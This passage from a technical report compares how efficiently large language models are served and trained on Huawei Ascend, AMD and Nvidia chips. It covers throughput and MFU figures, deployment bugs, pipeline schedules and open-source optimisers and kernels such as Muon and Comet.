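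TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* compares Huawei's chip with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In the table, prefill means processing the user's prompt, and decoding means generating the answer. The Blackwell figures for decoding and revenue are calculated from the reported shares.

| Per card | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 50% |
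| Prefill | 26,030 tokens/s | 77,740 tokens/s | 33% |
| Decoding | About 6,800 tokens/s | About 22,700 tokens/s | About 30% |
| Hourly revenue at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | About 320 yuan | 37% |

These results are better than a rule of thumb from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said it took four Huawei 950s to match one Nvidia GB300 (GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*). The December figures work out at 3.3 Ascends per Blackwell chip for decoding and 3.0 for prefill, but TecnoAndroid's decoding comparison is with the older GB200, so that ratio isn't strictly comparable with Liang's.

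Before the latest optimisations, each Ascend card generated 2,469 tokens per second, so matching one GB200 would have taken about nine cards. The new code is 2.75 times as fast. It uses CANN 9.3 and improved versions of DeepEP-Ascend and the attention library, and it spreads the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32.

Most of the gain seems to come from handling more answers at once. At 5.0 milliseconds per token, each user received 200 tokens per second, so a card producing 2,469 tokens per second was working on about 12 answers. At 4.7 milliseconds per token, a card producing 6,800 tokens per second works on about 32. This spreads the time spent reading weights over more answers. Each card also holds fewer experts, so it has fewer weights to read.

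Pre-training offers much less room for this kind of improvement because it is limited mainly by arithmetic speed, and DeepGEMM-Ascend can already come close to the chip's peak on favourable matrices. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT's FP8 peak at 17% of a GB200's, although Nvidia's advertised dense speed of about 5,000 TFLOP/s would make it 21%. If both chips ran equally close to their FP8 peaks, it would take five or six 950DTs to match one GB200. Better scheduling or communication could narrow the gap, but only if Nvidia's chips didn't benefit as much.

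The Ascend chip's share is 33% in prefill, slightly higher than in decoding. This is surprising because prefill also depends largely on arithmetic, so the chip might be expected to do much worse at it. Blackwell may be running further below its peak, or memory and communication may also be slowing prefill. Either way, the prefill result is a poor guide to how the two chips would compare in pre-training.

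Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that the median wait for the first token in live service was 277 milliseconds on Ascend and 205 on an unnamed rival platform. Ascend users then received 138 tokens per second, well below the 212 implied by TecnoAndroid's figure of 4.7 milliseconds per token, which probably comes from a more favourable test. DeepSeek didn't disclose what the chips, electricity or maintenance cost, so the revenue figures don't show which platform is more profitable.

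Another company couldn't reproduce this service from the published code alone, because DeepSeek didn't release the system that manages stored KV caches across servers or the schedulers that divide work between prefill and decoding. ServerNews reports that the October version needs at least 128 chips to run efficiently.

### Failures outside DeepSeek's own service

Developers without DeepSeek's expertise and Huawei's help may have a much harder time. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. One graded other models' answers, and the other had an image component added. Yu used vLLM-Ascend, the Huawei version of a popular program for running models, and had to apply 12 patches to get both working.

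Some of the errors appeared only after the software seemed to start successfully. In one case, the software reserved memory for V4's attention only if the configuration described a text model, so the version with images loaded normally but crashed on its first real request. Another error produced wrong answers without warning. The software merged V4's parallel streams of values wherever the model was split between two groups of chips. The next group then made identical copies of the merged stream, which erased the differences between the original streams.

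Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed, including a fused kernel for expert communication. Under sustained load, chips sometimes failed with memory-address errors and codes too vague to identify the cause. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, the queue grew, total output fell, and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

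Both models eventually worked correctly, and Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that engineering work is the main cost. The study covers one server with older chips and one line of vLLM-Ascend, and some of the faults may since have been fixed. It also lacks a controlled comparison with Nvidia chips on the same workloads. Still, vLLM's *Release Notes* independently list similar problems, including start-up failures with V4-Flash and possible hangs when another model processes long texts across four machines.

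Complaints about CANN go back further. TechRadar, citing two other publications, reports that a Huawei researcher said CANN made Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use, and that a Chinese developer complained about the many pitfalls of the 910B. Both complaints concern older products. The article also cites Epoch AI's finding that Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to port their training code. Smaller companies are less likely to get that help, so working code from DeepSeek could be especially useful to them.

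### ROCm ports for AMD chips

Open kernels are easier to move to AMD's chips than to Huawei's because AMD's work more like Nvidia's. AMD's ROCm software includes HIP, a programming interface that closely resembles CUDA, and tools that translate much CUDA code automatically. Highly tuned kernels still need rewriting because AMD's data-centre chips run threads in groups of 64 rather than Nvidia's 32 and have different matrix instructions.

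Even FP8 differs on AMD's MI300X, which uses a version of E4M3 whose largest value is 240 instead of the usual 448. DeepSeek's software scales each group of numbers to fit the higher limit, so a port to the MI300X has to scale them to 240 to avoid overflow. The newer MI355X supports the 448 limit.

AMD provides its own attention and matrix kernels in its AITER library. Another library, MORI, handles expert communication much as DeepEP does.

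Early benchmarks can be a poor guide to how well such ports will eventually run. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks V4's speed on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD systems from release day and reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days, most of it presumably from software. A gap between AMD and Nvidia on launch day may therefore reflect unfinished code more than slower hardware.

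AMD's port matters less for Chinese developers because its strongest chips fall under the same American rules as Nvidia's. A Chinese company that could get a licensed MI325X might also be able to get an H200 and keep its CUDA code. Renting chips doesn't avoid the rules either, since the limit of 12 million TPP equals only about 570 MI300Xs. Better ROCm software mainly gives unrestricted buyers an alternative to Nvidia.

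### Other Chinese chips

Chinese companies besides Huawei are adapting their software to DeepSeek's models. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads supported V4 on the day of its release, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said its FlagOS system could run V4-Flash on more than eight chip architectures, as EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports. These announcements show that the model runs on the chips, which is much easier to achieve than running it quickly or training it.

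AMD's software could reach China indirectly through Hygon. Hygon's programming platform, DTK, is similar to AMD's ROCm, so kernels ported to AMD chips may need less work to run on Hygon chips than code written for CUDA.

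## Training runs measured on Huawei and AMD chips

An efficient training run needs more than fast kernels. Thousands of chips have to work in step for months, and a delay in the memory, the links or the servers' main processors can hold up all of them. In the most detailed measurements on Ascend chips, Huawei reports an MFU of 30% and a research institute in Shenzhen reports 34%. DeepSeek's H800s reached 39% of their BF16 peak. The difference is small, but MFU doesn't show how many Ascend chips it takes to replace an H800, because an Ascend chip has a much lower peak.

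### Pangu Ultra MoE on 6,000 Ascend chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model resembles DeepSeek-V3, with latent attention and 256 experts in each MoE layer, but Huawei chose its dimensions to suit the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 model shapes on the Ascend 910B and picked one with wide layers because these do more arithmetic for each byte they move. It also favoured matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, which split evenly into the 16×16 blocks that Ascend's cube unit multiplies. A laboratory that moves an existing model to Ascend can't change its dimensions in this way.

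Huawei's original training software reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Four groups of changes raised this to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips. The table lists the changes in the order the team added them, with intermediate values calculated from the reported gains.

| Change | Gain over the previous step | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping to host memory | 16% | 21.9% |
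| Overlapping communication with computation | 11% | 24.3% |
| Less waiting for the server's main processor | 16% | 28.2% |
| Fused kernels | 6% | 30.0% |

The memory savings increased speed because the software no longer had to recompute whole layers in the backward pass. It recomputed only values that take little computation to restore and moved some of the others to host memory.

The team considered using DeepSeek's DualPipe to hide communication, but objected that it doubles the memory needed for parameters. They kept DualPipe's pairing of forward and backward micro-batches, but built it into a different schedule called virtual pipeline parallelism (VPP). VPP gives each chip several small pieces of the model instead of one large one, so later chips in the pipeline can start sooner. This cut idle time from 19.0% to 10.5%. The combined schedule hid 95% of the communication.

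The server's main processor was also a bottleneck, because it couldn't always issue operations fast enough to keep the chips busy. The team removed some of the points where a chip has to wait for the processor, and scheduled long matrix multiplications for when the processor needed time to prepare the next operations.

Uneven use of the experts caused further delays, since every chip waits for the busiest one. Huawei's software uses recent steps to predict which experts will be heavily used and moves them to spread the load. The team credits this with a 10% relative gain in MFU. The team rejected the simpler method of skipping tokens when an expert is full. Skipping tokens made the loss worse in tests on a 20-billion-parameter model, and the full-size model would have skipped about 8% of its tokens.

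Throughput allows a better comparison with DeepSeek than MFU does. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip, while each of DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540. After adjusting for the 5% more active parameters that Pangu Ultra MoE uses per token, one H800 matched the throughput of about six Ascend chips. At the Huawei cluster's rate, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 117 days instead of 54. Some of the difference comes from the H800's 8-bit arithmetic, and longer training texts may also have slowed the Ascend chips.

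Judging by the same figures, the two companies seem to calculate MFU differently. By the rule of six FLOP per active parameter, each Ascend chip did about 57 TFLOP/s of useful work. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), a report on a smaller Huawei model, gives a 16-bit peak of 256 TFLOP/s for the accelerators in Huawei's Ascend 800T A2 servers. If Pangu Ultra MoE was trained on the same accelerators, its MFU was 22% by this rule, compared with 35% for V3. Huawei probably included more of the attention computation in its count.

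The finished model was competitive at the time. It scored 83.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 84.0% for DeepSeek-R1, and 75.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5%. Huawei itself reported these scores and the MFU.

### Grouped experts in Pangu Pro MoE

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active. Huawei pre-trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. By the rule of six, that took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 39% as much as V3's pre-training. The run was well below 2026 frontier scale, but it was a full pre-training run, not just a speed test.

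Huawei changed the router in Pangu Pro MoE so that it always splits the work evenly across devices. For example, if four devices hold six experts each and a token needs eight experts, an ordinary router might pick four from one device and none from another, while Pangu Pro MoE's router must pick two from each. The model itself has 64 experts in eight groups, and every token uses one expert from each group, plus the shared experts.

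DeepSeek's router limits each token to four servers to reduce traffic, whereas Huawei's sends every token to every group to equalise the work. Both rules have to be part of the model before training starts.

According to *Pangu Pro MoE*, grouping cut the imbalance between devices, measured by differences in their run times for certain kernels, by more than half. Better communication, overlap and fused kernels, along with a different way of splitting the model across the chips, raised MFU by 35% relative to the baseline.

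### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

In July 2026, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a detailed account of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4, on Ascend 910C chips. The chips were part of a CloudMatrix384, a Huawei supernode. The institute started from DeepSeek's finished model and adjusted all its parameters to improve its operations research, which means turning problems such as scheduling and transport into equations a solver can work out. The model's average score rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

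The open-source training recipe reached an MFU of 11.67%. The institute's changes raised it to 34.22%, making training 2.93 times as fast. The large gain reflects the poor starting point as much as the final result. The recipe was slow because V4's unusual attention and layer connections didn't yet have efficient Ascend kernels, and because the recipe's way of splitting the model caused a lot of traffic between chips.

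The institute may not be independent of Huawei. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's claim that V4 was post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips, which is probably the same project.

*SLAI T-Rex* describes continued pre-training on specialist texts and fine-tuning on worked examples. Both stages use the same forward and backward passes as ordinary pre-training, so their speed is a reasonable guide to how fast these chips could pre-train a similar model. There is much less evidence on stability. The institute's example of a stable run trained the smaller V4-Flash for 800 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 839 million tokens. That is about 0.003% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train the model. The run finished without numerical errors, but it was too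 short to reveal the kind of failure that other laboratories have seen after hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Where the time went

Before making its changes, the institute measured how long each operation took during a training step on V4-Pro. Communication accounted for 52.2% of the time, and most of that communication was unrelated to the model's experts.

| Cause of the communication | Seconds | Share of communication | Share of all device time |
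|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 19.7 | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 15.0 | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Expert all-to-all | 5.9 | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek-V3's training also had a roughly 1:1 ratio of computation to communication, but most of its traffic was between experts. The supernode's fast links carried such traffic quickly. However, each device had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the original recipe had to use tensor parallelism across four devices, which adds traffic within every layer.

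The institute reduced this traffic by splitting attention over two devices instead of four and no longer splitting individual experts. This also left larger matrices, which the cube unit can multiply more efficiently.

Much of the time listed under pipeline parallelism was spent waiting, because a device that is ready to receive data counts as communicating even if the previous stage hasn't finished its work. The institute therefore replaced the ordinary 1F1B schedule with VPP, which Huawei had used for Pangu Ultra MoE.

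Devices are also idle before they exchange tokens, because the router must first determine how many tokens each expert will get. The shared expert processes every token regardless of the router's choice, so the institute moved the shared expert's computation into this idle period.

### Why the institute rejected DualPipeV

For this run, the institute rejected DualPipeV, the later version of DeepSeek's schedule for hiding communication, because it expected the schedule to need too much memory and save too little time.

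Even with VPP, the software reserved 51.7 to 54.6 of each device's 64 gigabytes of memory. According to *SLAI T-Rex*, DualPipeV would have roughly doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients and kept more intermediate results. The institute would then have had to use smaller micro-batches or recompute more values, which would have cancelled some of DualPipeV's benefit.

This may overstate the problem, because DualPipeV doesn't keep the second copy of the parameters that the original DualPipe does. Each device holds two different pieces of the model, but each piece is half as large if the number of devices stays the same. The extra intermediate results could still have exceeded the remaining 9 to 12 gigabytes of memory.

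The argument about time is stronger, because DualPipeV mainly helps by hiding the all-to-all exchange between experts, which took only 7.6% of device time. Hiding all of it would have made training at most 1.08 times as fast. VPP reduced the waiting between pipeline stages, which took far more time. The institute based its choice on these measurements and plans to study pipeline schedules further.

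Published efficiency code is therefore less portable than it may seem. DeepSeek wrote DualPipe for chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and slow links between servers. A CloudMatrix384 has less memory per device and much faster links, so DualPipe would save less time there and be harder to fit in memory. But Huawei found the underlying idea useful for Pangu Ultra MoE, because expert traffic was a serious problem on the cluster used to train it. How well a technique transfers seems to depend more on the system's memory and network than on who made the chip.

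### Swapping the optimiser and rewriting kernels

The institute freed up memory by moving the master weights and Adam's running averages to the servers' ordinary memory. The simple way to do this is slow, because the device has to load the data, update it and write it back in turn. The institute used double buffering, which divides the data into chunks and works on several at once:

1. The device updates the current chunk.
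2. Meanwhile, it loads the next chunk from host memory.
3. At the same time, it writes the previous chunk back.

If loading, updating and writing each take one second per chunk, processing ten chunks takes 30 seconds when the steps run in turn and 12 when they overlap across chunks. The freed memory can hold larger micro-batches, or more intermediate results so that fewer have to be recomputed.

Kernels were the other main problem. The matrix multiplication kernels already kept the cube unit busy more than 85% of the time, but the kernels for V4's sparse attention mostly moved data. The backward pass of this attention took 17% of all computing time, and during it the vector units did arithmetic less than 10% of the time. There were also far too many small operations. One training step launched more than 200,000 kernels, about 40,000 of which only converted numbers between formats.

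The institute built AuraKernel, a system in which a language model rewrites kernels and tests them on real Ascend chips. A solver first suggests how to divide the data into tiles. The language model then proposes changes to the code, and the system keeps a new version only if its results are correct and it runs at least 2% faster. In the attention kernel, neighbouring tokens used almost all the same stored entries, but the old code fetched them again for each token. Handling several tokens together made the backward pass 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

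AuraKernel's best result was a normalisation kernel that became 11.9 times as fast. Across 14 of the simpler kernels, the average speedup was 2.06 times.

The institute also merged chains of small operations into single kernels, which keep intermediate values on the chip. Speed-ups for individual kernels are a poor guide to how much faster a whole run becomes. SwiGLU's forward pass became 8.9 times as fast, but this saved only 1.3 seconds per step. The seven merged groups of operations together took 10.2 seconds before and 3.5 afterwards, a saving of 6.7 seconds, or about a sixth of the 40 seconds the devices spent computing.

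Most of this work recovers performance for Ascend users and doesn't help companies with Nvidia chips, which already have efficient versions of many of these kernels. Some of the ideas, such as fetching shared entries once for several tokens, could help on any chip.

### Half a chip or a whole one

Comparing the 910C with the H800 requires knowing what the institute counts as a chip. A 910C has two processor dies in one package and 128 gigabytes of memory in total. *SLAI T-Rex* lists 128 "NPUs" with 64 gigabytes each across eight servers, which strongly suggests that an NPU is one die, or half a 910C.

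Each of the two NPUs in a Huawei 910C has a 16-bit peak of about 376 TFLOP/s. At an MFU of 34.22%, one NPU does about 129 TFLOP/s of useful work, and the whole chip does about 257. DeepSeek's H800s did 385 TFLOP/s each, so three 910Cs would roughly match two H800s.

The comparison is still rough. It assumes that the institute calculated MFU from this peak and counted operations the same way DeepSeek did. The H800s also did most of their multiplication in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support.

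It is also unclear whether the reported cluster of 1,000 chips consisted of whole 910Cs or dies. Repeating V4-Pro's pre-training on it would take about 14 months if the chips were whole 910Cs running at this speed, and more than two years if they were dies. Either way, a cluster this size is useful for adapting a large model but far too small to pre-train one in a few months.

### ZAYA1 on AMD chips

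The best-known pre-training run on AMD hardware produced ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model that the American company Zyphra announced in November 2025. Zyphra worked with AMD and IBM and trained the model on 1,024 MI300X chips. It has 8.3 billion parameters, 760 million of them active. Training it on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2% of the compute used to train V3.

ZAYA1 is small enough to avoid many of the difficulties in the Ascend runs. At 16 bytes per parameter, its weights, gradients and optimiser data take up about 133 gigabytes. A single MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, so Zyphra didn't need to split layers or experts over several chips. The run shows that AMD's software can support complete pre-training on about a thousand chips, but it gives little evidence of how efficiently the same software would train a model the size of V3.

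| Model | Chips | Stage | MFU | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B | About 6,000 Ascend | Pre-training | 30.0% | Huawei |
| Pangu Pro MoE, 72B | About 4,000 Ascend | Pre-training | 35% above its starting point | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T | Ascend 910C | Post-training | 34.2% | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
| ZAYA1, 8.3B | 1,024 AMD MI300X | Pre-training | – | Zyphra |
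| DeepSeek-V3, 671B, for comparison | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | Pre-training | 39% | DeepSeek |

None of the Huawei or AMD runs combines frontier scale, pre-training and measurement by an outside group. Pangu Ultra MoE comes closest in size, but all its figures come from Huawei, which sells the chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own accelerators, so a developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia chips, but this doesn't show whether Ascend chips can do it at a reasonable cost.

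### DeepSeek-V4 and the plan for V5

It is unclear how much DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for training. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, while unnamed industry sources say DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips. Both accounts could be largely true if Huawei's chips handled a small part of the work, such as generating practice answers during post-training, and Nvidia's did the pre-training.

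Reports about DeepSeek's next model fit this explanation. On 3 November 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds, from the same report, that DeepSeek had so far used Ascend mainly to run finished models. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (2026) says the plan covers pre-training.

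Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as V5's main training chip and expects full training in 2027. If the plan goes ahead, V5 will be DeepSeek's first large model pre-trained on Ascend, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). At least two of these articles repeat the STAR Market Daily report, so they don't independently confirm the plan. The plan could also change if the chips arrive late or the software proves unstable.

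Training V5 would be a much harder test than the post-training of V4-Pro. If V5 needed as much compute as V4-Pro and each Ascend 950DT did 200 TFLOP/s of useful work, training on 5,000 of the chips would take about 112 days. A speed of 200 TFLOP/s is 20% of the chip's FP8 peak, the same share that DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. At half that speed, DeepSeek would need 10,000 chips to finish in the same time.

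The measurements on older Ascend chips are only a partial guide to how the 950DT will perform. The 950DT has more memory and supports FP8, so DeepSeek would have less need to split layers over several chips, and DualPipeV might fit in memory. But the chip's links are also much faster, so expert traffic would cause less delay to hide. DeepSeek will probably have to measure its own training steps on the new chips to know which of its techniques are still worth using.

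## Open training code from other Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek is the best-known publisher of efficient training code, but other Chinese laboratories publish it too. Moonshot AI developed a faster way to update a model's weights, ByteDance overlaps communication with computation inside kernels, Ant Group trains on a mixture of cheaper chips, and Zhipu AI publishes its reinforcement learning software. American companies also use much of this code, often on chips that China can't legally buy.

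### How Muon updates a model

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, long the usual choice, adjusts each weight separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot adapted Muon for large models.

A matrix of corrections usually has a strong effect in a few directions and a weak one in all the others. Muon makes the directions about equally strong, which stops the model from learning mainly along the dominant ones:

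1. It adds the new gradient to a fading total of earlier gradients, called the momentum.
2. It divides this matrix by its overall size, so that no direction has a strength above 1.
3. It applies the formula below five times, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration.
4. It rescales the result and subtracts it from the weights.

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

If the momentum is ten times as strong in one direction as in another, the strengths are about 0.995 and 0.0995 after step 2, and 0.70 and 0.71 after five rounds. Jordan chose the coefficients to raise small values quickly, so the strengths end up near 1 but not exactly 1.

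Moonshot added weight decay to Muon, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, because some had grown too large for BF16 to represent precisely. It also multiplied each update by 0.2 × √(the matrix's longer side). Without this scaling, Muon changes the weights in large matrices too little and those in small ones too much. For a 7,168×2,048 matrix, the scaling raises the typical change to a weight, before multiplying by the learning rate, from 0.012 to 0.2, about the same as with AdamW. Developers can therefore reuse the settings they tuned for AdamW.

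Muon keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which saves 4 terabytes of memory for a trillion-parameter model if each average takes 4 bytes. But Muon needs whole matrices, and ZeRO-1 splits them across chips. Moonshot's published version therefore gathers the pieces in 16-bit format before each update, which adds at most 25% to the optimiser's communication between chips. Liu and colleagues put the optimiser's share of training time at 1% to 3%.

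Nvidia measured Muon's effect on training speed with a larger model, which used the design of Moonshot's Kimi K2. On 256 GB300s, training ran at 1,051 TFLOP/s per chip with AdamW and 1,080 with Muon. However, 51 of those 1,080 TFLOP/s went into Muon's own arithmetic, so work on the model itself slowed by about 2%.

### How much compute Muon saves

Moonshot estimated that Muon needs 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss. The estimate comes from dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute. Moonshot tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon.

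The company also trained Moonlight, an MoE model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 37.2% on a coding test, compared with 29.3% for an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored almost the same, at 60.4% and 60.2%. But Moonshot compared them before the learning rate had fallen to its final level, and the ranking of two optimisers can change during that last stage.

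*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. It found that many claims of a twofold speed-up were based on comparisons with badly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. The advantage of Muon and similar optimisers over well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew.

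| Test | Models | Saving | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5B, dense | 48% of FLOP | 1.9 |
| *Muon* (2025) | Latent attention and MoE | 48–52% of FLOP | 1.9–2.1 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) | 0.1–4B | 10–15% of tokens | 1.11–1.18 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1B | – | 1.3–1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2B | – | 1.1 |

Of the three later tests, only *Muon* supports Moonshot's figure, and it used Moonshot's scaling rule to transfer settings between the optimisers. Muon's advantage may also shrink with scale, because AdamW's loss falls slightly faster in Moonshot's own curves as compute grows. If the curves still held at DeepSeek-V3's training compute, Muon would need about 70% of AdamW's FLOP. This estimate is very rough because it extends the curves nearly 10,000-fold and depends heavily on how Moonshot rounded them.

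A speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2 therefore seems a safer assumption than 2. After the 2% slowdown that NVIDIA measured, 1.1 becomes about 1.08.

Larger tests confirm that Muon works but don't settle how much compute it saves. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Nvidia on MoE models with up to 72 billion parameters. At the same batch size, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro with Muon and 54.5% with AdamW, but its coding score was the same with both. The largest runs used about 1.5% of V3's training compute.

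Muon's advantage was clearest with large batches. AdamW got worse as Nvidia increased the number of tokens per step, but Muon stayed stable at up to 100 million. Large batches let a developer spread each step over more chips, so Muon's stability most benefits companies with very large clusters. But Chinese developers also use large batches, and DeepSeek-V4's reached 94 million tokens.

Pre-training with Muon may make later fine-tuning less effective. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments at Carnegie Mellon. Muon always had the lower pre-training loss, but once the models had seen enough text, those trained with AdamW learned new tasks better and forgot less. AdamW moved ahead at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 tokens per parameter for models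 with 600 million.

Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter, or nearly 500 per active parameter, so by this trend AdamW would have been the better choice. But the largest model in the study was less than a thousandth of K2's size. Moonshot had tested fine-tuning on its 16-billion-parameter model and got the best results by using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning. When fine-tuned with AdamW, the model pretrained with Muon lost most of its advantage over the one pretrained with AdamW and scored lower on MMLU.

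### Stabilising Muon for Kimi K2

When Moonshot scaled Muon up, attention logits sometimes grew out of control. Logits are the scores attention uses to compare tokens, computed by multiplying queries and keys. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* reports that the problem occurred more often with Muon than with AdamW. A common remedy caps the logits after the multiplication, but the queries and keys themselves can keep growing.

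Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. If an attention head's largest score, S, exceeds the limit of 100, the software multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/S) after the update. For a score of 400, it halves both sets, so the same inputs would now give 400 × ½ × ½ = 100. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. By the rule of six, that took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 90% of V3's pre-training. The run is strong evidence that MuonClip is stable at this scale, but showing that it saves compute would require a comparison run with AdamW. The clipping itself adds little overhead. *Musec* (2026) found MuonClip the slowest of several Muon variants on small models, by at most about 6%.

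Copying Moonshot's success may still be difficult. According to *Dion3* (2026), older versions of PyTorch and Megatron happened to divide the optimiser's data in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions don't. K2's many small experts also kept the matrices small, and Moonshot's way of splitting the model spread Muon's work across the chips with little extra traffic between them. A laboratory training a dense model on newer software would have more work to do.

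### ByteDance's overlapping kernels

ByteDance's Comet overlaps the all-to-all exchange inside an MoE layer with computation, and it was released before DeepSeek-V4's method of processing experts in waves. In *Comet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that communication took an average of 47% of the running time of several popular MoE models on eight H800s.

A simple way to overlap the two is to split the tokens into two halves and compute on one while the other is in transit. This leaves the chip idle during the first and last transfers, and smaller groups of tokens make the multiplication less efficient. Comet keeps the normal tile size and changes the order of the work:

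1. It sorts each expert's tokens by where they come from, and starts with tiles of tokens that are already on the chip.
2. While the chip works on those, the other tokens arrive over NVLink.
3. In the expert's second multiplication, it computes the first few columns of the output for all experts, instead of finishing one expert at a time.
4. It combines and sends those columns while the chip computes the next ones.

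Like DeepEP, Comet reserves some of the chip's processors for communication. In one configuration, the best number to reserve was 18 with 4,096 tokens and 26 with 16,384. ByteDance compiles several versions of the kernel in advance and tests which is fastest for each setup.

Comet made single MoE layers 1.96 times as fast on average and whole models 1.71 times as fast. It hid 86.5% of the communication. If communication takes 47% of the time, hiding that share should make a model about 1.69 times as fast, which is consistent with the 1.71 figure. On Nvidia L20s with links of only 25 gigabytes per second, single layers ran 1.19 to 1.46 times as fast.

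These tests used one server at a time and much smaller models than V3, so they provide little evidence about InfiniBand traffic. ByteDance says it also uses Comet on clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs and has saved millions of GPU-hours, but gives no details that an outsider could check.

Much of the gain on one H800 server makes up for its slowed NVLink. NVLink on an H100 is 2.25 times as fast, so communication would take about 28% of the time instead of 47%, and the same overlap would give a speed-up of 1.32. By this estimate, a factor of 1.28 out of the H800's 1.69 speed-up is recovered performance. For DeepSeek-V3, where InfiniBand caused most of the delay, the equivalent factor was 1.12.

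ByteDance publishes Comet alongside Flux, an earlier library that does the same for tensor parallelism. The company reported that Flux made training up to 1.24 times as fast on 128 GPUs. ByteDance's Triton-distributed project extends the Triton kernel language so that programmers can write kernels that overlap communication with computation in Python, for both AMD and Nvidia chips.

### Software for reinforcement learning

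ByteDance's most widely used release is probably verl, a framework for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes practice answers and then learns from them, and each step works best with the model split across the chips in a different way. Verl uses one program to control the order of the work, and it moves the model's weights directly between the two layouts without a full second copy. ByteDance reported 1.5 to 20 times the throughput of earlier systems. The highest figures come from comparisons with slow systems, so they are a poor guide to what a well-run laboratory would gain.

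Zhipu uses its slime software for its GLM models. Slime connects Megatron, which handles training, with SGLang, which generates answers. A shared buffer passes prompts and finished answers between them, so they can run on separate chips. This helps with long tasks in which a model uses tools, because some answers take much longer than others.

Zhipu has more reason than most laboratories to care about domestic chips, because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Its report on GLM-5 describes adapting the finished model to run on seven families of Chinese chips, including Ascend, but does not describe pre-training it on them. The company says it trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips, but that model is much smaller than GLM-5.

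### Ant Group's cheaper chips

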